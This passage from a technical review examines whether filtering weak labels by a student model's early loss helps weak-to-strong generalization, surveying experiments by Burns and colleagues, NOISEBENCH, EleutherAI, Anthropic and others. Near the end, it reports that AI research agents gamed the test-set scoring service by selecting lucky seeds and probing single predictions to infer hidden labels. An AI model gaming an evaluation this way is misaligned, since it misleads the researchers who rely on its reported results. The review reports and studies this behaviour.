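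The definition refers to a particular student because a mistake can be predictable for one model and effectively random for another. With unlimited data, a capable enough student could learn to predict all of its supervisor's mistakes. In practice, data is limited, so it matters which mistakes the student learns to predict and how soon.

The earlier example had 1,000 weak labels, 250 of them wrong. A loss cut-off that kept 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones gave a purity of 92.3%. If the student has learned to predict many of the errors, the same cut-off might keep 70% of the wrong labels. It would then keep 600 correct labels and 175 wrong ones, for a purity of 77.4%, barely above the 75% without selection. Two thirds of the 225 discarded labels would be correct.

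A small calculation shows how the task and the supervisor's mistakes compete at the start of training. Suppose the supervisor calls a review "positive" whenever words of praise outnumber words of criticism, which gives the right answer 75% of the time. The student is a linear classifier with two features. The praise feature is +1 or −1 and always matches the weak label. The sentiment feature is +r or −r and always matches the truth, so r measures how prominently the student represents the task. Both weights start at zero. After one step of gradient descent, the student's score for the weak label is proportional to

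- 1 + r²/2 if the label is correct
- 1 − r²/2 if the label is wrong

A positive score means the student favours the weak label. The praise feature contributes 1 in both cases. The weight on the sentiment feature grows in proportion to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, because the feature agrees with the weak label on 75% of reviews and contradicts it on 25%. The factor r appears once in the gradient and once in the score.

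With r = 1, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the student already accepts the wrong labels. Their loss is still slightly higher than the correct labels' loss, but in a real dataset, differences in difficulty between examples could easily hide this gap. With r = 2, the scores are 3 and −1, and the student rejects every wrong label. The turning point is r = √2 (about 1.41). A student that represents the task prominently enough can therefore reject perfectly predictable errors at first. With enough training, though, it comes to rely on the praise feature, because only that feature fits every label.

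### Imitable, random and mixed errors

Burns and colleagues directly varied how predictable the errors were. Their simplest experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers to judge as right or wrong. They recorded a medium-sized language model's internal activations on each question and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on those activations. The weak supervisor's probe used only the first k activations. The student's probe used more, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples with true labels, then used them to give hard labels to another 13,000.

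The student was not much more accurate than this fully imitable supervisor. On test questions it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have been copying mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited training data and a mild penalty on large weights.

They then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became substantially more accurate than the labels it trained on. Nothing in the activations predicted which labels were wrong, so the student could learn only the task.

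One experiment combined random and predictable errors by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, because it removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

Suppose this supervisor labels 750 of 1,000 examples correctly, and random flips then change 200 labels. The flips make 150 correct labels wrong and 50 wrong labels correct, which leaves 650 correct. A student that has learned to reproduce all the supervisor's original labels agrees with the 800 unflipped ones, of which 600 are correct. Keeping only the labels that match the student's predictions raises purity from 65% to 75%, the supervisor's original accuracy, and cannot raise it further. This removes the 150 errors that the flips introduced and the 50 labels they corrected by chance, but it keeps the supervisor's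 other 200 errors.

These experiments show what a student has learned by the end of training. Burns and colleagues report accuracy and agreement but not the loss on individual examples during training, so an error that the student can fully imitate might still have had a high loss at first.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues started from the true labels of several language datasets and flipped as many as a particular weak model had got wrong. They chose the labels to flip in five ways:

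- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the examples where the ceiling model was most confident and correct

Students' PGR varied widely across these label sets and the weak model's own labels, even though all of them had the same accuracy. A supervisor's error rate is therefore not enough to predict how well its student will do, but it is the only property of the errors that co-teaching takes into account, through the forget rate.

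Burns and colleagues also tracked how often the student agreed with the labels during training on three of the datasets. When the errors came from a weak model, the student often generalized well at first and then began to learn them. When the labels were flipped on the longest prompts, it learned the errors much faster. When the labels were flipped at random, it often kept improving throughout training and did not learn the errors.

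These differences make sense if students learn errors sooner when many examples share a simple cue. Every long prompt with a flipped label trains the student towards the same rule, which is to reverse the answer when the prompt is long. Random flips share no rule, so their effects on the student mostly cancel. A weak model's errors do have a pattern, but it may be complicated, or depend on features that the strong student represents less prominently than the task itself. In that case, the student learns the task before the errors, and small-loss selection has to happen after the first and before the second.

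Flipping labels where the ceiling model is unsure puts the errors on hard questions, where the student's loss is likely to be near ln 2 whether the label is right or wrong. When the flips are instead on questions the ceiling model finds easy, a pretrained student may already know the answers. Those wrong labels would have a very high loss before finetuning and should be the easiest to find, provided the student doesn't first learn from them. These are only expectations, because Burns and colleagues did not measure losses for either kind of error.

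### The weak label in the prompt

Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which imitation was trivial. They added to every prompt a sentence that gave the weak label as an opinion ("correct" or "incorrect") and asked what the model thought. The student could then match every weak label by copying one word.

| Training method | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, weak label in the prompt |
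|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

Ordinary finetuning recovered almost none of the gap. The confidence loss helped on several tasks, but its average of 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108, so the true average may be no better than zero.

A student that copies the label in the prompt has the same low loss on correct and wrong labels, so selection by loss is no better than chance. Real prompts rarely contain the supervisor's answer, but a student could predict it nearly as well if it has learned from its training data how people judge that kind of question. Burns and colleagues ran the test because they expect future models to predict human judgements very well.

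### Human errors on photographs

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three crowd workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions of the labels. Labels chosen by majority vote are wrong for 9% of images, and those from a single worker are wrong for about 18%. The "worst" version uses a wrong answer whenever any worker gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong.

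To test whether these errors depend on the input, they sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar-looking images. They compared the workers' errors in each group with random label flips that had the same rates of confusion between classes. The two patterns differed far more than expected by chance (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶).

Wei and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 image network on both kinds of labels and counted an image as memorized when the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. At the same noise rate, the network became confident about wrong labels more readily when people had made the errors. They say this happens because the images that people mislabel tend to be ambiguous or misleading. They present the result only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

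Predictable errors did less damage to methods that select examples. The last column shows how much more accurate each method was when random flips with the same class-level rates replaced the human errors.

| Method | Accuracy on the "worst" human labels | Gain with random flips instead |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 77.7% | 9.0 points |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 2.6 points |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 0.3 points |

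JoCoR's gain was 2.4 points. On the hundred-class version, ordinary training gained only 1.2 points, and co-teaching+ and JoCoR did slightly better with the human errors. Human labels are therefore harder for ordinary training, at least with ten classes, but selection still works with them.

One possible reason is that people disagree. If 40% of the labels on a certain type of deer photograph are "horse" and the rest are "deer", a network that has learned these frequencies has a loss of 0.51 on the correct labels and 0.92 on the wrong ones. The correct labels still have the lower loss, even though the error is partly predictable. If 60% were "horse", the order would be reversed. Gui and colleagues' condition therefore has to hold within each group of similar inputs, not just for the class as a whole. A single weak model is harder to handle than a crowd because it may mislabel nearly every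 input of a given type.

### Real errors in named-entity recognition

The evidence from text is less encouraging. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compares several sources of labels for the same news sentences: experts, crowd workers, automatic matching against databases of names, a combination of hand-written rules and other models, and GPT-3.5. The task is to find names of people, places, organizations and other entities, as in the BERT experiments by Tänzer and colleagues.

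For each source, they also made two artificial versions with about the same amount of noise. One changed labels uniformly at random. The other matched how often the source confused each pair of classes but chose the affected words at random. They finetuned XLM-RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model, on each version and tested it on clean labels. Scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted entities that are right with the share of true entities that the model finds. With clean training labels, the model scored 94.0.

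| Source of the labels | Noise | Real errors | Class-matched random errors | Uniform random errors | Only fully correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| Crowd, correct answer if any worker gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Name databases | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 83.1 |
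| Rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 | 81.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 | 75.7 |

The model resisted uniform noise well and lost much more accuracy to real errors. Most of the difference comes from class-level confusions. Average scores fall from 91.4 with uniform errors to 76.9 with class-matched ones, and only to 74.4 with real ones. (The class-matched versions contain slightly more noise than the real ones when measured by whole entities, so this probably understates the effect of the remaining patterns.)

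Real and random label errors differ most clearly in when the model fits them. In longer runs of 100 epochs, Merdjanovska and colleagues scored the model's predictions on the training sentences after each epoch against both the noisy and the clean labels. With class-matched random errors, the clean score was higher in the early epochs, and the model fitted the wrong labels only later. With real errors, the noisy score was higher from the beginning. The same happened with a smaller pretrained model. A randomly initialized model also began to fit the crowd workers' errors from the start, so pretraining was not the cause.

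For ordinary accuracy, the gap between these two scores has a simple meaning. On correctly labelled examples, agreeing with the label and being right are the same thing, so any gap must come from the mislabelled ones:

agreement − accuracy = share of wrong labels × (memorized fraction − retained fraction)

As before, the two fractions are the shares of mislabelled examples on which the model predicts the wrong label and the true label, respectively. If agreement is higher than accuracy, the model predicts the wrong label more often than the true one on these examples. F1 follows this formula only approximately, but the noisy scores suggest that the models were already copying a large share of the real errors by the end of the first epoch.

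That first measurement came after about 150 updates, so the model might have briefly ignored the errors before then. Burns and colleagues observed this behavior within a single epoch.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested how much early stopping or sentence selection could help. Stopping at the epoch that scored best on the clean test set raised the average score over the six noisy versions only from 74.4 to 75.1. Training only on the sentences whose labels were all correct raised it to 84.7. Selection could therefore improve the score much more than early stopping, if a method could find those sentences.

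Confident learning, a standard method for finding label errors, trains models on part of the data, uses their predictions to flag suspicious labels in the rest, and drops the sentences that contain them. The average score was 74.3, about the same as with no selection. This is what one would expect if the errors are predictable. For example, models trained on noisy labels often mistook organizations for places, but models trained on clean labels did not.

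None of this tests small-loss selection directly, because Merdjanovska and colleagues did not rank examples by early loss. The supervisors were also not weaker than the student. GPT-3.5 is generally more capable than XLM-RoBERTa, though it was poor at this task. A student that understood the task much better than its supervisor might have learned the task before it learned the supervisor's errors.

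### How often strong students copy their supervisors

Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agrees with its supervisor on test inputs. With ordinary finetuning, agreement was high in all three settings and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be copying some mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right 75% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, they agree on a wrong answer for at least 10% of inputs. The supervisor is wrong on 25% of inputs, so the student copies at least 40% of its mistakes.

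A student can copy most of its supervisor's mistakes and still be more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose the student in this example has an accuracy of 80% and agrees with 85% of the weak labels. Since 25% of the labels are wrong, the memorized fraction exceeds the retained fraction by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. With two classes the fractions add up to one, so they are 0.6 and 0.4. The student therefore copies 60% of the mistakes, and selecting the labels it agrees with gives a purity of 70/85, or 82.4%. This is somewhat cleaner than the full set, which has a purity of 75%, but a positive PGR doesn't show that the student's loss separates correct labels from wrong ones well.

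A developer can partly check whether the student is copying the supervisor's mistakes without knowing which labels are wrong. If the student's agreement with held-out weak labels rises above the supervisor's estimated accuracy during training, the student has started to copy mistakes. Low agreement doesn't rule out copying, because a student that agrees with only 70% of the labels could disagree with all the wrong ones or agree with all of them, depending on how many correct labels it disagrees with.

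The best evidence for small-loss selection is that larger students agreed less with the supervisor than smaller ones did, especially on the examples it got wrong. This happened even though larger students had more capacity to imitate the supervisor and Burns and colleagues did not stop their training early. The trend also appeared when they measured cross-entropy loss instead of agreement. Wrong weak labels were therefore easier to distinguish from correct ones with a larger student, at least at the end of training.

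The trend with size is compatible with the earlier finding that students far more capable than their supervisors overfit the weak labels within one epoch. Overfitting is measured against a student's own peak performance, so a large student can lose several points after its peak and still copy fewer mistakes than a small one.

The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so the student copied fewer than half of those mistakes. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, the student imitated the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but its final accuracy did not improve.

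They are cautious about the trend with size because it comes from finetuning on relatively little data and because their students were not specially trained to predict small models' outputs.

### A case where early separation is provable

Some theoretical work supports the objection. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* shows that, for a regression problem, a student trained on biased weak labels doesn't converge to the truth. According to Uzunoğlu and colleagues' summary of recent theory, students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these.

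Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, describe one structure that does. Each input in their two-class model consists of three patches, each a d-dimensional vector. Two patches contain signals related to the class, and the third is random noise. For a given class, easy signals always point in the same direction, while hard signals can point in either of two opposite directions. An input may contain only easy signals, only hard signals, or one of each.

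The weak supervisor is a linear model. It can't learn the hard signals because their opposite directions cancel out, so it is right half of the time on inputs with only hard signals, whatever its weights are. After training, it is almost always right on the other inputs. The student is a two-layer network that can respond to both directions of a hard signal, so it can in principle classify every input correctly.

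The student learns the hard signals from mixed inputs, which contain both easy and hard signals. The supervisor labels those inputs correctly by using the easy signal, so the hard signal is also paired with a correct label. The student can then apply what it has learned to inputs that contain only hard signals.

The theorem requires a large amount of data:

n ≥ C σ² d log T / (p_b ‖ν‖²)

Here n is the number of weakly labelled examples, σ the size of the noise, p_b the share of mixed inputs, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signals, T the longest training time considered, and C a large constant. Other conditions require that

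- mixed inputs greatly outnumber inputs with only hard signals
- easy signals are easier to learn than hard ones
- the dimension is high
- the network starts from small random weights and takes small steps

Under these conditions, Oh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the student predicts the true class of every training example at some early point in training. It then agrees with every correct weak label and contradicts every wrong one, so a loss cut-off at ln 2 would keep all the correct labels and discard the rest. The student is also almost always right on new inputs at that point, so a developer who could recognize that point could stop training there. Selection would be useful for continuing to train without learning the errors.

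In a simulation with 20,000 examples, the student's test accuracy became nearly perfect early in training, compared with 85.1% for its supervisor. With further training, the student fitted the wrong labels and its accuracy fell. Oh and colleagues don't prove this decline, but their explanation is much like the gradient argument for memorization. Mixed inputs were only as common as inputs with just hard signals in this simulation, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

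The separation theorem doesn't cover students with little data. With 2,000 examples, the student eventually fitted nearly all the weak labels and still outperformed its supervisor. But its accuracy on the training labels rose faster than its test accuracy, so it was fitting individual examples before it had fully learned the task. Early loss would probably be less reliable for identifying wrong labels with this little data.

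The result also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. They all fall on one type of input, where the supervisor guesses rather than being consistently wrong. Many other examples contain the same hard signals with correct labels, and no signal ever points to the wrong class. A supervisor that mistakes ironic praise for real praise violates two of these conditions, because it is wrong about most ironic reviews and the words of praise point to the wrong class.

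### Which errors early loss can detect

Whether early loss can detect an error depends on which inputs the student treats alike at that point. If most labels in such a group are correct, the student learns to predict the correct label, and the wrong labels have a high loss. These groups are likely to be broad early in training. As the student learns finer distinctions, it may find groups in which the supervisor is usually wrong.

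Suppose a supervisor labels 800 plain reviews with 90% accuracy and 200 ironic ones with 15% accuracy, for 750 correct labels in total. While the student distinguishes reviews only by their true sentiment, 75% of the labels for each sentiment are correct. Its loss is 0.29 on correct labels and 1.39 on wrong ones, so a cut-off at ln 2 keeps all the correct labels and discards all the wrong ones. Once the student also distinguishes ironic reviews from plain ones, it learns to give the ironic ones the wrong label. The same cut-off then keeps 720 correct labels and 170 wrong ones, and purity falls to 80.9%. The discarded labels include the 30 correct ones on ironic reviews, which the student needs most.

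Early loss can therefore detect random errors, and it can also detect guesses on hard inputs if the student learns the relevant concept from other examples. It can't reliably detect errors that follow a simple cue, such as the length of the prompt or a keyword, because the student may learn the cue as early as it learns the task. It also can't detect mistakes that the student already shares with its supervisor from pretraining.

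The student may or may not be able to predict a real weak model's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students often learned the task before they learned these errors, which leaves a window for selection that may be shorter than one epoch. The window should be longest when the student represents the task much more prominently than it represents the supervisor's pattern of errors. That may be true of a large language model supervised by a small one. It is less likely when the supervisor is a person, because a model pretrained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people say, including their mistakes.

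## Experiments that filter weak labels for strong students

The fourth premise behind small-loss selection is that the student learns more from the examples left after filtering than from the full set. Otherwise, even a filter that reliably finds wrong labels isn't worth using. Several groups have tested this premise on labels from weaker models, though seldom with the student's loss as the filter. Some methods judge a label by the student's loss or predictions, some by the student's internal representations, and others by the supervisor's confidence or activations. Filters based on these signals make different mistakes, so the success or failure of one is weak evidence about the others.

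### Losses that give less weight to disputed labels

Burns and colleagues tried a loss function that works much like a soft version of small-loss selection. Generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 for noisy labels, replaces −ln p with

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the student's probability for the given label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, and a label to which it gives 0.1 keeps only 20%.

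They found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. None of their other experiments comes closer to the small-loss criterion, so this is mild evidence against it. They call the experiment preliminary and say they did not tune each method carefully. The loss also leaves disputed labels with considerable influence. In the example, the disputed label has about twice as much influence on the student's update as the accepted one, compared with nine times as much under ordinary cross-entropy. Co-teaching would remove the disputed label from the update.

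Their auxiliary confidence loss did much better. It trains the student towards a blend of the weak label and the student's own prediction:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction

To get the hardened prediction, the method sorts each batch by the student's probability for class 1 and assigns 1 to the top half and 0 to the bottom half. This assumes that the classes are balanced. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises from 0 to a final value of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

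Suppose the supervisor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the student's hardened prediction is "negative".

| α | Target for "positive" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 |

Once α reaches 0.5, the target never favors the supervisor's answer over the student's when they disagree, however confident the supervisor is. A weak label can still make the student less sure of its answer, but can't directly train it to give the opposite one. For the largest students, α reaches 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. The method therefore relies on the student learning the task from the weak labels early, before it learns the supervisor's errors, which is close to the premise behind small-loss selection.

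With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning. EleutherAI tried it with an 8-billion-parameter student, a size at which Burns and colleagues had seen little effect. The loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

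The confidence loss blends label and prediction in the same way as Arazo and colleagues, but uses the same α for every example instead of a weight based on the example's loss. Its success therefore doesn't show that low losses mark correct weak labels.

Later work changes the loss in a different way, by swapping the roles of the two models. Reverse cross-entropy is −Σ p(c) ln q(c), where p now stands for the student's probabilities and q for the supervisor's. With two classes, a label pushes the student's score with a strength of

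p(1 − p) ln[q / (1 − q)]

A weak label of 0.5 has no effect, and a label of 0.99 has about eleven times the effect of a label of 0.6, so the weight of each example depends mostly on the supervisor's confidence. Because of the factor p(1 − p), labels also have little effect on a student that is already sure of its answer. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that reverse cross-entropy consistently beats standard cross-entropy when each is combined with the confidence loss.

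The gains can be small, though. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses reverse cross-entropy where the supervisor is unsure and standard cross-entropy elsewhere. On a dataset about harmless replies, with GPT-2 as supervisor, this raised the accuracy of a larger GPT-2 from 93.9% to 94.8%. The confidence loss gave 94.5%.

### Dropping the labels that probes dispute

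EleutherAI tested filters that remove examples outright. It trained two simple classifiers, a logistic regression and a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours, to predict the weak labels from the pretrained student's activations. The student was Llama 3 8B, and the activations came from the middle of its 32 layers. EleutherAI then dropped the 10% of examples on which the classifier disagreed most with the weak label and finetuned the student on the rest. Another filter, TopoFilter, links examples with similar activations and keeps the large connected groups that share a label. Its first step alone removed more than 10% of the examples on seven datasets.

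All three filters did poorly compared with ordinary training on all the examples. They beat it on some of the 21 datasets but did badly on many. The filters selected examples using the student's representations, not its loss.

Dropping 10% of the labels can't improve purity much. If 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the best filter would remove 100 of them and raise purity from 75% to 83.3%. If only half of the dropped labels are wrong, purity rises to 77.8%. The classifiers also learn from the weak labels, so they can learn the supervisor's predictable errors and then disagree with correct labels.

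There are two more reasons not to treat this as a test of small-loss selection. First, the filters relied on classifiers that generally did worse than the finetuned student, both when EleutherAI used their predictions as final answers and when it used them as replacement labels for the student. Second, the student trained with the confidence loss by default, so it could already override labels that conflicted with its own predictions, which left less room for a filter to help.

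One of EleutherAI's other experiments did use the student's predictions. The student trained only on examples it was unsure about, skipping any it was confident about in either direction. This removes the labels with the highest losses, as small-loss selection does, but also those with the lowest. The method was not convincingly better than ordinary training, and neither was relabelling the data with the trained student and then training a fresh copy.

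EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, no filter could help much. EleutherAI adds that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

### Two methods from Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the methods behind Anthropic's much higher PGR scores. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel on the two-class task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 with methods that included training only on labels the supervisor was confident about.

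One of the agents' methods reached 0.62 using changes in the student's loss. Its name for the signal is epiplexity, which here means the fall in an example's loss between the first and the last time the student sees it. The method has four steps:

1. Split the data in half, finetune the student on the weak labels in each half, and use it to label the other half. These predictions replace the weak labels.
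2. Finetune another copy on the new labels and record how far the loss on each example falls.
3. Leave the labels unchanged for the 60% of examples with the largest falls. Move the others towards 0.5, gently at first and then more strongly for the smallest falls.
4. Finetune the final student on all the examples.

The method keeps every example. If the softening follows a square law, as the pseudocode suggests, a label of 0.9 would become 0.8 for an example at the 20th percentile and 0.5 for one at the bottom.

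A large fall in loss is very different from a low loss, as these four cases show.

| Example | First loss | Last loss | Small-loss selection at the start | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student already predicts the label | 0.11 | 0.05 | keep | soften |
| The student learns the label | 1.20 | 0.22 | drop | trust |
| The student memorizes a wrong label | 2.30 | 0.22 | drop | trust |
| The student never fits the label | 2.30 | 2.10 | drop | soften |

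The two rules agree only about the last case. The score of 0.62 is therefore evidence that the history of an example's loss may be useful, but not for the small-loss criterion. The score also reflects the whole recipe, so replacing the weak labels in the first step could account for much of the gain, as could showing the student each pair of replies in both orders.

The other method, Overlap Density, scored 0.75 and does discard data. It reads the pretrained student's representation of each example and combines four scores:

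- whether a classifier trained on other examples predicts the weak label
- whether the example's nearest neighbours have the same weak label
- whether the example has many close neighbours
- whether the supervisor is fairly confident without being nearly certain (ideally, it gives its preferred answer a probability of about 0.89)

The student trains on the class-balanced half of the examples with the highest combined scores. The first two scores resemble EleutherAI's filters, which failed. But Overlap Density discards five times as much, tests its classifier only on held-out examples, and includes the supervisor's confidence. It also uses a different task, on which ordinary finetuning left much more room for improvement. Any of these might explain the different results.

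High values on the first two scores mean that the student can predict the weak label from the other examples. Wrong labels can be predictable in the same way, so the method could keep many of them. Wen and colleagues do not report what fraction of the kept labels are correct.

All of these scores are hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and see the PGR on the test set each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. If an agent tries 100 equally good methods and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score will be about 0.13 above the average by luck. Variation of that size couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.75, but it could easily reverse the order of 0.62 and 0.75.

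Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. They also changed one test prediction at a time and inferred the true label from the change in PGR. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues conclude that such methods need testing on entirely new datasets. The best method, with a PGR of 0.97, carried over to mathematics and coding, while a second carried over only to mathematics. The second relied on the student's answers before finetuning, so it was neither of the two methods above.

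Anthropic also tried one method at production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The method had scored 0.78 in the search. It estimates the probability that each weak label is correct by combining the student's prediction before finetuning with a model of how often the supervisor errs on examples of that kind. At production scale, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

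For instance, suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, which it does 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. If the student's prior opinion gives A a probability of 0.3, the probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.43

and the method overrules the supervisor. If the student has no opinion, the result is 0.64 and the weak label stands. In the production test, the student's opinions were too faint to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those opinions in a poor way, by having the model answer "A" or "B" in a single token. The null result is a warning about any filter that depends on the student's prior knowledge, and it leaves Epiplexity and Overlap Density untested at that scale.

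### Using the student's answer where it knows better

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep every question and choose between the supervisor's label and the student's. They finetune the student to estimate P(IK) (for "I know"), the probability that it knows the answer. They train it for this on ARC, a set of science questions with true answers, labeling each question "know" or "don't know" according to whether the student answered it correctly.

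On the target task, the student trains on its own answer when P(IK), its estimate of whether it knows the answer, is above 0.8. On other questions it trains on the weak label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of questions with similar representations. Whether the student agrees with the supervisor doesn't affect this choice. This avoids one problem with small-loss selection, which drops every label that strongly contradicts the student, even when the student is guessing.

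The table gives PGR for a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor. SciQ has science questions, and the other two sets test reading comprehension.

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Adjusting weak labels towards similar questions | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
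| Learning P(IK) without using it | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Using P(IK) to choose labels | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The full method beat every alternative, including a loss related to reverse cross-entropy. But much of the gain came from training the student on ARC with true labels, even when the method ignored the resulting estimates. The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the choice of labels, which added between 3 and 8 percentage points of PGR.

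It is less clear whether the estimates are reliable on harder tasks. A student that had learned P(IK) on ARC scored a question it could answer above one it couldn't in 89% of random pairs on SciQ, about 80% on the two reading tasks, and only 48% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, which is no better than guessing. A student trained on GSM8K itself reached 69% there. Lang and colleagues describe these results as a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties, but the failure on mathematics is a serious limit because developers would most want to use the method on hard tasks that have no true labels.

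### Reading the supervisor's activations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues score each weak label with a trust function, which estimates how likely the label is to be correct. Their trust function is a small network that takes as input the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. They train the network on questions with known correct answers, so they can mark each of the supervisor's answers as right or wrong. Then they apply it to new questions and train the student on the labels with the highest scores.

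The table compares several ways of choosing the same number of examples. The supervisor has 1 billion parameters in the first column and 0.6 billion in the others. The question-answering scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training labels | Questions, OLMo2-13B | Questions, Qwen3-14B | Chess, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 73.8% | 79.4% | 0.0% |
| Weak, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% | 38.1% |
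| Weak, supervisor most confident | 75.1% | 85.7% | 37.5% |
| Weak, two supervisors agree | 76.7% | 85.1% | not tested |
| Weak, highest trust | 80.9% | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| True | 81.2% | 87.0% | 39.9% |

These results are the best evidence for the fourth premise. Better selection produced a better student when the architecture, amount of data and training procedure were held fixed. Selecting by the supervisor's confidence or by agreement between two supervisors helped much less and sometimes hurt.

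The size of the benefit depends on how much damage randomly chosen weak labels do. Training on them left OLMo2-13B 6.5 points below the student trained on true labels, but Qwen3-14B only one point below. In chess, the supervisor solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. If it did about as badly on the training puzzles, more than nine in ten of the randomly chosen labels were wrong, yet the student trained on them solved 38.1%. The student scored zero before finetuning, probably because it wasn't answering in the required form. Even mostly wrong moves could teach it that form, and it may already have known a good deal of chess.

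Purity is a poor guide to these gains. On the difficult mathematics problems, where purity was only 0.69, a four-billion-parameter student reached 22.0% on a competition test. It scored 19.6% with randomly chosen weak labels and 22.9% with true ones. (Training there used reinforcement learning, with the weak labels as the standard for rewarding answers.)

The main drawback is that training the trust function requires true labels on a related dataset. For question answering and mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and used it on others. For chess, they trained it on puzzles of the same kind as those it later scored. It worked less well when transferred between different types of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A human supervisor also has no activations for a network to read, although her confidence or response time might serve as a rough substitute.

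The paper also offers a replacement for the forget rate. The developer checks a small sample of weak labels on the target task against true answers and looks for the lowest trust threshold that keeps errors acceptably rare. If n of the checked labels pass a threshold and a share r of those are wrong, the true share among all passing labels is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

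If 500 labels pass and 5% of them are wrong, the bound for δ = 0.05 is 10.5%. In one test with a target of 10%, the chosen threshold kept 16.1% of the labels. The same procedure would work with the student's loss in place of the trust score. The bound holds exactly only for a threshold fixed in advance, so a developer who tries many thresholds needs a stricter version.

### Filtering removes hard questions

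Burns and colleagues also filtered by the supervisor's confidence, keeping the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped only when the labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, and not when accuracy was 70% to 80%. The supervisor's confidence predicted its accuracy well, so the selected labels must have been cleaner, but training on much less data and on easier questions evidently cancelled the benefit.

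Another experiment separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of wrong labels by using only true labels. A question's difficulty was the size of the smallest model that reliably answered it. Students trained on questions up to a chosen difficulty, and every training set had the same size. Students generally became more accurate as harder questions were included, but the accuracy of smaller students fell again once the questions were too hard for them. A dataset with no wrong labels can therefore still be worse than another of the same size because its questions are too easy.

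In chess, models finetuned on easy puzzles with true labels improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

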